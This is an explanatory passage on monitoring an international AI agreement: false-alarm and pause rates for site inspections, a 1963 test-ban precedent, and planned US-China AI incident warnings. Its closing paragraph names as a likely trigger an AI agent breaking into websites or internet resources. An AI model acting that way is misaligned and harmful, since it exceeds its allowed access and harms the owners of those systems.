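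Responding faster would cause more unwarranted pauses. If inspectors ran the checks monthly instead of yearly, with the same error rates per check, unwarranted pauses would become 12 times as frequent, or about one every four and a half years. With yearly checks, pausing after two unexplained alarms instead of three would raise the rate of unwarranted pauses from one every 54 years to about two every three years. It would also raise the share of violations that trigger a pause from 78 to 91 per cent.

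Whether that is a good trade depends on how common violations are. If one in 1,000 of the yearly claims about sites is false, pausing after exactly two unexplained alarms leads to about eight unwarranted pauses for every violation it stops. A government should accept the more sensitive rule only if it thinks letting a violation continue is more than eight times as bad as an unnecessary pause. It would easily accept the rule if it expected the violation to produce a catastrophically dangerous model, but not if it thought the likely result was a modest commercial lead.

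One argument for requiring corroboration is the cost of switching off a large cluster, which Baker and colleagues expect could be high. Another is that investigations expose secrets. Daley describes a feedback loop in which a state that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave more doubt, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access. Better analysis software can make this worse, because it can also infer a company's research schedule from the data it uses to spot violations.

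False alarms do more harm between rivals. Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser under President Biden, said Chinese officials "naturally view" American proposals for limits as a trap, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). A government with that suspicion would probably see a pause caused by a false alarm as an attempt to slow it down.

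Daley also gives a precedent for how hard it can be to agree on a number. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not findings from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Daley suggests that the parties to an AI agreement test the equipment together before they commit to positions. Scientists did this for the later test ban, but it took them two decades.

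### What the United States and China have discussed

The United States and China have so far discussed a channel for warnings, which is much less than a monitoring agreement. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, according to the Los Angeles Times. That November the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

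The U.S.-China summit in September 2026 ended without a formal agreement on AI, though American officials announced plans for an incident line (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a channel for rapid warnings about serious AI incidents (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

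Under the AI incident channel that the US and China are planning, each government would report incidents involving its own models, so the channel needs a reporting threshold but no inspectors or fusion rule. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country.
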